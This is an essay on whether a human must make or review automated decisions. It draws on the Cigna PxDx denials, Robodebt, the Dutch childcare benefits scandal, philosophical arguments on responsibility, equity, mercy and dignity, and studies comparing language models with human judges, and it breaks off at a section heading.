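In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large US health insurer. The system checks each billed test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't among them, the system marks the claim for denial, and a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signs the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

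Cigna documents showed that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled. One director denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

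Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for one of the patients, himself a doctor, because it was not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. In his case, the problem was both the signature on the original denial and Cigna's own failed review on appeal.

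Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that a denial did not stop anyone from receiving care because the review came after treatment. The former executive who developed PxDx confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but said the system only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. He could be right about many of them, since the 1.2-second figure shows how little the doctors reviewed but doesn't measure how often the list was wrong. A congressional letter to Cigna, which ProPublica also reported on, cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent, but that rate was for denials of prior authorization, a separate process in which the insurer decides before treatment.

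Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and California law allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that Cigna's reading, which would let the algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plain language of the plans. It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

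The ruling is a limited victory for the patients, because the court did not find that Cigna's doctors had actually worked this way. At that stage a court assumes that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The court also found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had not gone through PxDx. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut. On 30 October the Californian plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Cigna's reply is due in January 2027 under the timetable the parties had proposed.

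If the allegations are correct, Cigna had well-qualified humans in the loop, and one of them signed every denial before it took effect. But their qualifications made no difference, because signing a batch of denials required no medical judgment.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency went further and removed most of the human checks. Between 2016 and 2019, its Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits. The averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden income.

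Staff had previously investigated many such mismatches, for example by asking an employer for pay records, but under Robodebt the person had to prove the debt was wrong. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the scheme wrongly calculated that hundreds of thousands of people owed money, and recovered A$1.76 billion with little or no human oversight. A court ruled it illegal in 2019. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later called it "crude and cruel" and found that it had caused at least three known suicides. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring its total repayment and compensation costs to A$2.4 billion.

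A clerk who merely approved Robodebt's averaged figures would have produced the same debts, although the scheme is often used as an argument for keeping a human in the loop. Its victims needed someone to obtain their payslips. Officials could also have stopped it altogether. The royal commission found that government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that averaging was not a lawful basis for these debts, but officials went ahead.

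### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, even though human officials were part of the process throughout. Many parents had made small mistakes, such as failing to pay their own share of the childcare costs. The authority demanded that they repay the entire benefit for the year, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

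From 2013 the authority used a program that scored applications for risk and treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials did not learn why the program had scored an application highly. Knowing only that an application was suspicious made it harder to examine fairly, especially if the suspicion came from the applicant's nationality.

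Officials, not the program, demanded the repayments, under a strict reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. On that reading, an official who sympathised with a mother over a missing payment of a few hundred euros had no power to reduce her debt. When one of the authority's own lawyers advised in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, her superiors did not follow the advice.

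The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data-protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in December 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data, and 3.7 million euros in April 2022 for keeping an unlawful blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Compensating the parents has taken years.

Unlike Cigna's doctors, the Dutch officials had files to examine and often spent a long time on them. They exercised judgment, but they presumed guilt and worked under a rule that prevented leniency. A law requiring a human to approve every repayment would have changed very little, because humans were already approving them.

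### The argument from responsibility

Even if reviewers catch few mistakes, somebody may need to answer for the decision. If a refusal leaves a sick woman without an income, she can reasonably expect someone to defend it, admit that it was wrong or bear the consequences. A program can't do any of this, so it seems that a human must make the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, regard holding humans accountable as the main reason for human intervention.

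In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument that a machine can do harm for which nobody is responsible. People are normally responsible for what they do only if they know enough about what will happen and have some control over it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine knows how it will behave, and an operator who follows the instructions can rely on that. But a learning machine keeps changing its behaviour in response to its experience. Matthias argued that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it does, so it would be unjust to hold either responsible for the harm. The machine is not responsible either. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which no human can justly be held responsible for the harm a machine does.

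This argument assumes that people must foresee the particular harm to be responsible for it. The benefits agency's managers can't predict that the program will refuse the warehouse worker, but by testing it they can learn that about one refusal in ten is wrong. If they then use it, they are choosing to accept that error rate. Similarly, a drug company may sell a medicine that will seriously harm one patient in 10,000. It doesn't know which patient, but people still hold it responsible for deciding to sell the drug, testing it properly and warning about the risk. If the managers never tested the program, they are responsible for that as well.

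The law can also make an organisation pay for harm that nobody in it could have prevented. An employer is often liable for an employee's mistakes even if no manager was at fault. This lets victims be compensated, but there may still be nobody to blame, since an organisation can owe compensation without having done wrong.

Even if someone must answer for a decision, it doesn't follow that a human must make it, because designers, managers and ministers can answer for a program without deciding any of the cases. Lazcoz and de Hert treat human intervention mainly as a way for an organisation to comply with the law and prove that it does. They argue that it will not work without wider governance, such as assessing the risks before the system is introduced and throughout its use.

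Moor accepted that computers are causally, but not morally or legally, responsible for their decisions. "One cannot sue a computer", as he put it. He concluded that humans have a continuing duty to test the computer's competence and to justify using it. At the benefits agency, someone could fulfil part of this duty by re-examining a random sample of refusals every month, without having to approve any refusal before it goes out. Moor did not think that humans must always be able to override a computer. If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people intervened, he thought there would be a good moral argument for preventing intervention. The only thing he would never let computers decide is what our basic goals and values should be.

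Moor also saw that economic pressure could undermine this duty. A duty that belongs to humans in general is easy to neglect, and large organisations divide work so finely that everyone can blame someone else. The engineer can say that the manager set the cut-off, the manager can say that the engineer vouched for the program, and the minister can say that both assured her it was lawful.

Robodebt shows that assigning individual responsibility afterwards can be hard even when the system is predictable. Its averaging was simple arithmetic that any official could have understood. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption commission, which heard from 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report in 2026. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, a critical opinion piece, complains that accounts of the investigation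 all but exonerated a former minister and a senior public servant.

Whether a reviewer deserves to answer for a decision depends on what they were able to do about it. A supporter of human decisions could reply that naming a reviewer for each case solves this problem, but that only identifies a person and doesn't show that they deserve to be held responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can end up absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over what happened. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it at the operator's expense.

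One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot switched itself off and left the pilots to fly by hand. They misunderstood the situation and stalled the plane. Automation also contributed, because it had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them when the speed readings had failed. Elish objected to public accounts that blamed the crash mainly on pilot error.

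The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. After the warehouse worker appeals, her lawyer finds the employer's letter in the file, and the agency explains that a reviewer missed it. He had two minutes for the case and had been warned about his low output. If the agency only disciplines him, it has treated him unfairly, and the program will make the same mistake with the next claimant. Wagner's border police are in a similar position. They are personally liable for mistaken searches, but according to him, no framework makes the software's developers liable. He points out that blaming the human hides the system's role, so nobody corrects the system.

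Nominal reviewers are sometimes at fault, though. A doctor who signs a letter saying that a test was medically unnecessary, without having looked at the patient's file, is endorsing a judgment she did not make. She could have refused, though that would probably have hurt her career. A content moderator paid a few dollars an hour has much less choice. Wagner suggests that liability should rise with a person's actual control over the decision. He cites as a model European aviation rules, which protect front-line staff from punishment for mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence.

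The human also does not always end up taking the blame. The patients sued Cigna rather than its doctors, and the Australian and Dutch governments paid most of the cost of their own scandals. Elish warns about what can happen when an organisation can plausibly blame an individual's mistake, which is harder after hundreds of thousands of similar decisions than after a single crash.

### A rubber stamp or open automation

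If the reviewer approves everything, the warehouse worker receives the same refusal she would have received from the program alone, but she may be worse off. An official's signature on the letter suggests that someone has considered her illness and found her fit for work, which could discourage her from appealing. Even if she suspects that a program made the decision, she may have lost some of the legal protection against solely automated decisions because an official signed the letter. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the affected person has no right to be told about a human in the loop or to contact them.

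Rubber-stamping also uses up money that could pay for real reviews. Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours on 300,000 denials. In that time, they could have reviewed 1,200 patients' claims for five minutes each.

A requirement that an organisation only pretends to meet can still help people. The Californian plaintiffs have a case because their plans and state law promised them a doctor's decision. If Cigna had been free to automate its denials openly, they could have complained only that the denials were wrong. Human reviewers can also reveal what happened, as former Cigna doctors did when they told reporters how the batches worked. But both advantages depend on someone finding out about the practice. One plaintiff says he learned about it from ProPublica's article, although his denial letter had indicated that PxDx was involved.

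Whether open automation is better than a rubber stamp therefore depends on what the agency offers with it. The warehouse worker is better off if the agency admits that a program refused her claim, explains why, and offers a review by someone with time to read the file. If the agency only admits that a program refused it, she learns how the decision was made but loses any claim she had under a law that promised human involvement.

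Wagner proposes applying the rules for full automation to quasi-automation too. An organisation would then gain nothing from a nominal reviewer. It would have to either give reviewers enough time and authority to decide, or provide the safeguards required for automation. This seems right, but some of those safeguards help only people who ask for them. Cigna estimated that 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If the 400 people whom the benefits agency wrongly refuses appealed at that rate, 20 would get a real review.

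## Exceptional cases, discretion and mercy

Suppose a wrongly refused claimant appeals and gets a reviewer with time to read her file. People who want a human in this role often say that only a human can see why her case is different, because a program applies what is usually true and somebody has to notice when it isn't true of her.

### Aristotle on equity

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. Legislators therefore go by what is mostly true, knowing that the law will sometimes go wrong. He attributed these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to any fault in the legislators or the law. When the words of a law cover a case the legislator overlooked, Aristotle thought it right to decide the case as the legislator would have if he had known of it. He called this equity, and defined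 it as a correction of law where the law fails because it is general.

Aristotle's example in the *Rhetoric* is a law against wounding someone with iron. A man who hits another while wearing a ring has broken this law, but he has not done the kind of wrong it was meant to punish. An equitable judge would notice the ring, understand why the law mentions iron, and use discretion to set the wording aside. In doing so, the judge completes the legislator's work rather than acting on his own opinion of the law. Aristotle assumed that this judge would be a person, but his definition of equity describes only what the correction is, not who must make it.

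### Woodson v. North Carolina

The law at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) left no room for equity, because it made death the only possible sentence for first-degree murder. Four men had robbed a shop in June 1974, and one of them shot the cashier dead. James Woodson waited in the car with a rifle. He testified that another of the men, Luby Waxton, had hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along. The prosecutor let a third man, who had gone into the shop, plead guilty to lesser offences, and he went to prison. Woodson maintained his innocence and refused to plead guilty. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder, so the death sentence was mandatory.

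The Court voted five to four to overturn the death sentences of Woodson and Waxton. Three of the five justices in the majority wrote that the law treated convicted people "as members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass" and shut out any "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind". The other two rejected the death penalty altogether. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of Famous Supreme Court Decision Has Made a New Life*, the ruling also spared 120 other people on death row.

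In Woodson's case, a human prosecutor brought the charges, human jurors heard his story and a human judge pronounced the sentence. The three justices still found the procedure incompatible with respect for humanity, because none of these people could act on what they had learned about him. A law that only requires a human in the loop would not have helped him. The case's implications for a machine that did take such facts into account are less clear. The justices required "consideration" of the offender's character and circumstances, and in 1976 they had no reason to ask whether anything but a person could consider them.

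They also limited their conclusion to the death penalty. For prison sentences, they regarded individual treatment as "enlightened policy rather than a constitutional imperative". A benefits claimant therefore cannot use *Woodson* as a legal argument, although the moral objection to treating people as interchangeable applies beyond executions.

### Individual justice and generalisation

Some writers think that a machine can't avoid treating people as members of a group. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve the ideal of individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. A program that learns from past claims seems to violate this ideal by design. Its low score for the warehouse worker means only that people with similar records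 were usually fit for work.

Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from patterns in a population, whereas the law has traditionally tried to understand the individual through careful evaluation. Eric Loomis made much the same objection when he said his risk score judged him as a member of a group.

Humans generalise too. A reviewer who reads in an employer's letter that the warehouse worker could not finish her shifts, and concludes that she is too ill to work, is relying on what he knows about multiple sclerosis and about how often employers lie in such letters. Without these generalisations, he could conclude nothing from the letter. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even seemingly direct evidence, such as an eyewitness's testimony, depends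 on generalisations. If individual justice means deciding without generalisations, humans can't provide it either.

This reply leaves a weaker version of the ideal intact. A program with a fixed list of inputs uses the same kinds of information about every claimant, whereas a reviewer can start with the claimant's circumstances and use whatever general knowledge they call for, including knowledge nobody expected to be relevant. But not every machine has the program's limits. A language model that reads the whole file can also respond to facts nobody listed in advance, so one has to test whether it responds to them well.

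### Missing facts and facts without weight

A machine may treat an exceptional case as an ordinary one because it lacks the fact that makes the case exceptional, or because it has the fact but gives it no weight. These failures look the same to the claimant but need different remedies.

The warehouse worker's claim fails because the program doesn't read her employer's letter and so misses a fact. A reviewer or better software could correct this by reading the letter.

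Suppose a scaffolder with a spinal injury has 30 days to return a medical form. He spends most of that time in intensive care and returns it on day 41. The hospital automatically sends the agency the dates of his stay, and the program records them correctly. But under the agency's rules a late form ends the claim, whatever the reason, so the program refuses him. More information would not help. He needs a decision-maker with the discretion to excuse the delay. A clerk who had to follow the same rule would also refuse him, perhaps with regret, just as Dutch officials demanded that parents repay whole years of childcare benefit over small mistakes.

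The agency could write an exception for people in hospital. But another claimant might miss the deadline because a gas explosion has closed her street and the form is in her flat. As Aristotle pointed out, no list of exceptions can anticipate everything. The agency might do better to accept late forms from anyone with a good reason, but then a person or a machine has to judge which reasons are good.

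### Mercy

If the agency accepts the scaffolder's form, it gives him what he deserves, because he qualifies for the benefit and did nothing wrong. This is equity, whereas mercy treats people better than they deserve. Suppose a roofer hid cash earnings while claiming, and rightly owes the agency a year's benefit. If his daughter then dies and an official cancels the debt out of compassion, the official shows mercy, because her death doesn't make the fraud any less wrong.

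*Woodson* involved both equity and mercy. If Waxton had threatened to kill Woodson, then Woodson deserved less punishment than a willing robber, and it was equitable to spare him. The state court had found overwhelming evidence that Waxton planned the robbery and fired the fatal shot. If that was right, and the state could justly execute anyone for such a murder, a jury that spared Waxton out of compassion would have shown mercy.

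Some philosophers doubt that officials should show mercy at all. Jeffrie Murphy set out the difficulty in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. A judge who punishes an offender less than he deserves seems to act unjustly, but if he deserved the lighter sentence, she has been just rather than merciful. Mercy makes more sense for a private creditor, who can give up money owed to her. The official who cancels the roofer's debt gives up the public's money, so he needs the public's authority.

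It seems that nobody can be owed mercy, because if the roofer had a right to have his debt cancelled, the official would only be giving him his due. He may still be entitled to have someone consider his request. A condemned prisoner can't demand a pardon, but he can complain if the governor throws petitions away unread. If the official cancelled another bereaved father's debt but not his, the roofer could also ask why, because the state owes both men equal treatment even when neither has a right to the cancellation.

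The agency might program some leniency, for example by cancelling the debts of anyone whose child has died in the past year. The people who adopted this rule may have acted out of mercy, but once it is in force, the roofer is entitled to the cancellation. A clerk or program that applies the rule shows no more mercy than one that applies a tax allowance. The roofer might well prefer this, because he keeps the money and doesn't have to plead with anyone. But the rule won't help a man who has lost the brother who raised him.

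A language model with authority to cancel debts after reading debtors' letters is a harder case. It would have no rule to apply, and its decisions could depend on a debtor's grief. If mercy requires compassion, the model shows mercy only if it can feel compassion, which is doubtful. One could still call the treatment merciful, just as one can call a mousetrap humane even though it feels nothing.

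If no one can relent, people in the roofer's position lose their last hope, and legislators lose a source of information about whether the law is too harsh. When the American states made the death penalty mandatory for murder and other serious crimes, juries often refused to convict defendants they believed guilty. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, Pennsylvania responded in 1794 by limiting the mandatory penalty to the worst murders. Juries there and elsewhere still refused to convict, and in 1838 Tennessee became the first of many states to let juries choose the sentence. A program that convicted everyone the law covered would not have given legislators this evidence that the law was too harsh.

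People might also stop expecting anyone to relent. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, describes Re and Solow-Niederman's distinction between "equitable justice", in which judges have some discretion, and "codified justice", the routine application of standard procedures. In their model, law and technology develop together, and legal values change as they do. A society that automates its decisions may come to care more about standardisation and no longer see the scaffolder's refusal as a failure.

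### The case against discretion

Juries have also used this power to protect the guilty from justice. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the two men who had murdered Emmett Till, a black fourteen-year-old. They later admitted the killing to a magazine.

North Carolina had adopted its mandatory death penalty law in an attempt to comply with *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the Supreme Court rejected laws that let juries impose death without any standards. The justices in *Woodson* said the law had only "papered over" the problem of jury discretion, because jurors who thought a death sentence too severe could still acquit, and no court could review their reasons. On the same day, the Court upheld other states' laws that gave juries standards to guide their choice. Justice Harry Blackmun, who had dissented in both *Furman* and *Woodson*, concluded in 1994 that the Court could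 not achieve both consistency and individual treatment.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the general case against discretion in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. They cite research on American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent, although applicants were assigned to judges at random. They also describe an experiment in which 208 federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on whether to imprison the offender in only three.

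The same official can also decide differently from day to day. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites research finding that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites a famous finding that favourable parole rulings became rarer as a session went on and more common again after the judges' meal breaks, along with a rebuttal. Critics pointed out that the order of the cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come just before a break. The parole finding may therefore be a poor example of this variation, but the asylum figures don't depend on it.

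Noise especially harms the claimants whom discretion should protect. If one reviewer would accept the scaffolder's excuse and another would not, his outcome depends on luck, whereas under a strict rule he would at least have known what to expect. Discretion also allows prejudice and poor judgment, as with the bail judges who mostly predicted less accurately than an algorithm when they overrode it.

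Not all variation is noise, however, because discretion is meant to let reviewers treat different cases differently. The agency could check for noise by secretly giving the same ten late forms to several reviewers and seeing where their decisions differ. It could also let reviewers depart from the rules only in the claimant's favour, as a governor can shorten a sentence but not lengthen it. But the agency would still discriminate if reviewers mostly made exceptions for people who resembled them.

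### Language models as judges

Older scoring programs could not weigh a claimant's excuse because they could not read it. Language models can read it, and researchers have begun to compare how these models and human judges treat such facts.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment previously run on 31 American federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had behaved the same way, whereas the judges had been influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

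A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom". The experiment can't show which. An equitable judge responds to facts that show why the law doesn't fit the case, such as the scaffolder's weeks in intensive care. A war criminal's likeable personality is not obviously such a fact, so the judges who were moved by it may have been biased rather than merciful.

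Posner and Saran's 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared how the newer GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to an imaginary car accident. A strict rule governed the choice in some versions and a looser standard in others. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in 52 percent of cases. Posner and Saran caution that a standard gives judges some leeway, so apparent inconsistency may be an attempt to avoid an unjust result.

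That defence is weaker here than in the war crimes case. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that sympathy did not significantly affect the judges this time, and that they made mistakes even under the strict rule. If they were departing from the law to do justice, it is unclear what injustice they saw.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is the most direct test of equity. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced the law against justice in the particular case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties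 or to predict what judges would decide, but they remained far more rigid than the humans.

These results count against the claim that machines can't respond to particulars, since the models did so when instructed. But the models were bad at weighing both a rule and the reasons against it, as equity requires. If the agency told such a model to apply the 30-day deadline, it would probably refuse the scaffolder. If the agency told it to be just, it might also excuse people who had simply forgotten. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be better at this. Greater ability won't necessarily help, though, because in the car accident experiment the strongest models followed the letter of the law most closely.

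The agency might avoid the problem by writing an exception for good reasons into its rules, so that a model that granted one would still be following the law. The model would then have to judge what is reasonable. Courts use this idea in disputes ranging from contracts to accidents, as Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) explains. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about reasonableness. The models' typical answers were fairly close to people's, but people's answers varied much more.

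Other experiments have also found that models are more consistent than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) gave two imaginary criminal cases to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. The study treats this as a sign of accuracy, assuming that the average is a minimal standard. But averaging removes good insights as well as quirks. If three of the 123 judges had noticed something important that the others missed, their sentences would count as errors.

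Consistency also depends on keeping the same model. Computertrends reports that in the car accident experiment, Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every case and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92 percent, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout in only 50 percent. Two agencies using different models could therefore disagree as much as two officials do. A speaker in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* objected that designing these models involves random and arbitrary choices. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that the models are not yet fit for judges' chambers.

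Consistency also doesn't prevent bias. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models returned guilty verdicts in 21 percent of cases and humans in 49 percent, but both were biased against white defendants. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had reported the crime sooner, which made little difference to the humans. An agency that gives every claim to one model applies any such bias to all 10,000 claimants, with no chance that a more lenient official will decide some of the claims.

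Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if they correctly predict what a good human judge would decide, because their predictions would come from correlations in legal texts. Weizenbaum similarly objected to what a computer bases its decisions on, but the scaffolder might reasonably not care about that if he gets his benefit. The objection matters more in practice in exceptional cases, where few earlier texts describe anything similar and the correlations may be misleading.

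In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner gives a different reason for keeping humans. Models learn from judges' published opinions, which often leave out the real motives for a decision. The models therefore learn an official story in which judges simply follow the law, and the reasons the models give may not be what produced their decisions either. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His point is that people can argue with a human decision-maker, not that a human would decide such cases more accurately. However, an official who hides her motives is also hard to argue with.

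## Being heard and judged by another person

Posner's reason for wanting a human judge does not depend on accuracy. Some lawyers and philosophers go further and argue that a machine's decision can wrong someone even when it is correct. Suppose the benefits agency's program correctly refuses a former postman with a damaged knee, because he can still do desk work and the agency pays only people who can't work at all. The program read his file properly, the letter gives him the true reason, and a careful caseworker would have sent the same letter. If he still has a complaint, it must be that no human decided his claim.

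### Dignity and the object formula

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that people must always treat humanity as an end and never only as a means. The word "only" matters, because every taxi passenger uses the driver as a means, but the driver has agreed to this and earns money from it. In the 1950s the German lawyer Günter Dürig turned Kant's idea into a test for the state, now known as the object formula. It holds that the state violates a person's dignity if it makes them a mere object of its actions. The argument about the postman would then be:

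1. The state may not treat a person as a mere object.
2. If the state lets a machine alone decide about a person, it treats that person as a mere object.
3. Therefore, such a decision wrongs the person, even if it is correct.

Few people dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on what counts as treating someone as a mere object. Huq cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Court objected that the state would be treating the passengers as objects and depriving them of their rights by killing them to save people on the ground. The agency, by contrast, doesn't sacrifice the postman for anyone, and it applies the law to him correctly.

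An older ruling by the same court, from 1969, is closer to his case. The court said that the state could not forcibly register and catalogue someone's whole personality, even for anonymous statistics, because this would treat them like a thing. But the case concerned a household survey that human officials carried out, and the court allowed the survey. A year later, in a wiretapping case, a majority of the judges said that people are often objects of the law in a harmless sense, because they have to obey it whether it suits them or not. They held that the state violated someone's dignity only if it showed contempt for their worth as a person. Three dissenting judges thought this test was too strict. In their view, the state must not treat people impersonally, like objects, even if it means well.

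On the majority's test, the postman has no complaint, because using a well-tested program to apply the law to him does not express contempt. The dissenters' test suits the argument better, but it also applies to careless bureaucracy. If Cigna's doctors signed denials without reading them, they treated patients about as impersonally as anyone can. An official who stamps the postman's refusal without opening the file treats him more impersonally than a program that takes every page into account. A defender of the second premise therefore needs to explain why consideration by a machine is always impersonal in the sense that matters, and the object formula does not explain this.

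The state might also treat someone as an object by judging them on what other people have done. Huq thinks this worry has some force when an official has to establish what happened in the past. In his example, a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes that the screen is blue now, and a friend who walks past sees that it is. If both are wrong, the owner was merely unlucky, but something may be wrong with the friend's eyesight. Her belief depended on what the screen showed, whereas the owner would have believed the same thing whatever it showed. Similarly, an agency that accuses a claimant of fraud because nine in ten people with her record commit it would have accused her even if she was honest. This is a good reason not to accuse people on statistics alone, but a human can make the same mistake, and a program that checks the claimant's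 payslips avoids it.

Le Moli (2022), in *AI vs Human Dignity*, argues that dignity can legally require a human to act even if a machine would perform better, which she calls human "underperformance". The case for being judged by a person depends on this claim, but most of her examples concern surveillance and data: cameras in changing rooms, employers' intrusive questions, and the publication of employees' ratings. Having a guard watch the changing room in person would not make it any more dignified. She also discusses an automated British benefits system that may shut out people with poor digital skills. A human at a counter would help them, but mainly by enabling them to claim their benefits. Her examples show that dignity limits what the state and companies may do to people, with or without machines, but they don't show that a correct automated refusal violates it.

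Appearing before a human can also be undignified. Huq describes a powerful stranger airing and judging a claimant's flaws, perhaps in a few minutes and perhaps while disliking people like her. He thinks an impersonal machine may often protect her dignity better. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues on related grounds that governments can promote freedom and equality by automating decisions that would otherwise need an official's discretion. It draws on theories in which people are free and equal when nobody dominates or ranks above them. A postman who must please a caseworker is in her power, even if she is kind. But automation may only move this power to whoever controls the program. A manager whom the claimants will never meet has power over all 10,000 of them if he can change the cut-off overnight.

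### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that humans catch machines' errors to "wear thin" as technology improves, so they look for one that does not depend on errors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment in the same way.
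2. A machine is not.
3. Therefore, a machine should not judge people.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror in a burglary trial could one day face a burglary charge, so she can look at the defendant and think that it might have been her. They argue that this makes her verdict an act of self-rule, in which citizens judge one another, instead of something an outsider imposes. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. On this view, a machine is disqualified because it has no stake. Even a conscious machine would still be an outsider if nobody could convict or impoverish it.

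Some human judges would also fail this test. A country's citizens can't claim asylum in it, so an official who rejects an asylum seeker will never make the same claim to her own government. One could reply that the roles need only be reversible in imagination, because she might have been born in the country the applicant fled. But she still faces no actual risk, which makes it harder to call her decision self-rule.

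Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. It may therefore be necessary when humans judge but not when machines do. One such end might be to give those in power a reason to be fair. The agency's managers and the ministers above them can fall ill too, and if the program would decide their own claims, they have some reason to make it a good one, though less if they are rich enough not to need the benefit. But this only makes them think about claimants in general, whereas a juror hears one defendant's story and can imagine having done what he did.

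Brennan-Marquez and Henderson might say that this reaction is what matters. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they argue that role reversal facilitates mercy, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Their argument supports keeping humans where they have the authority to be merciful, as juries in effect do when they acquit. It offers little help to the postman, because his caseworker would have no such authority.

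### Reciprocity and answerability

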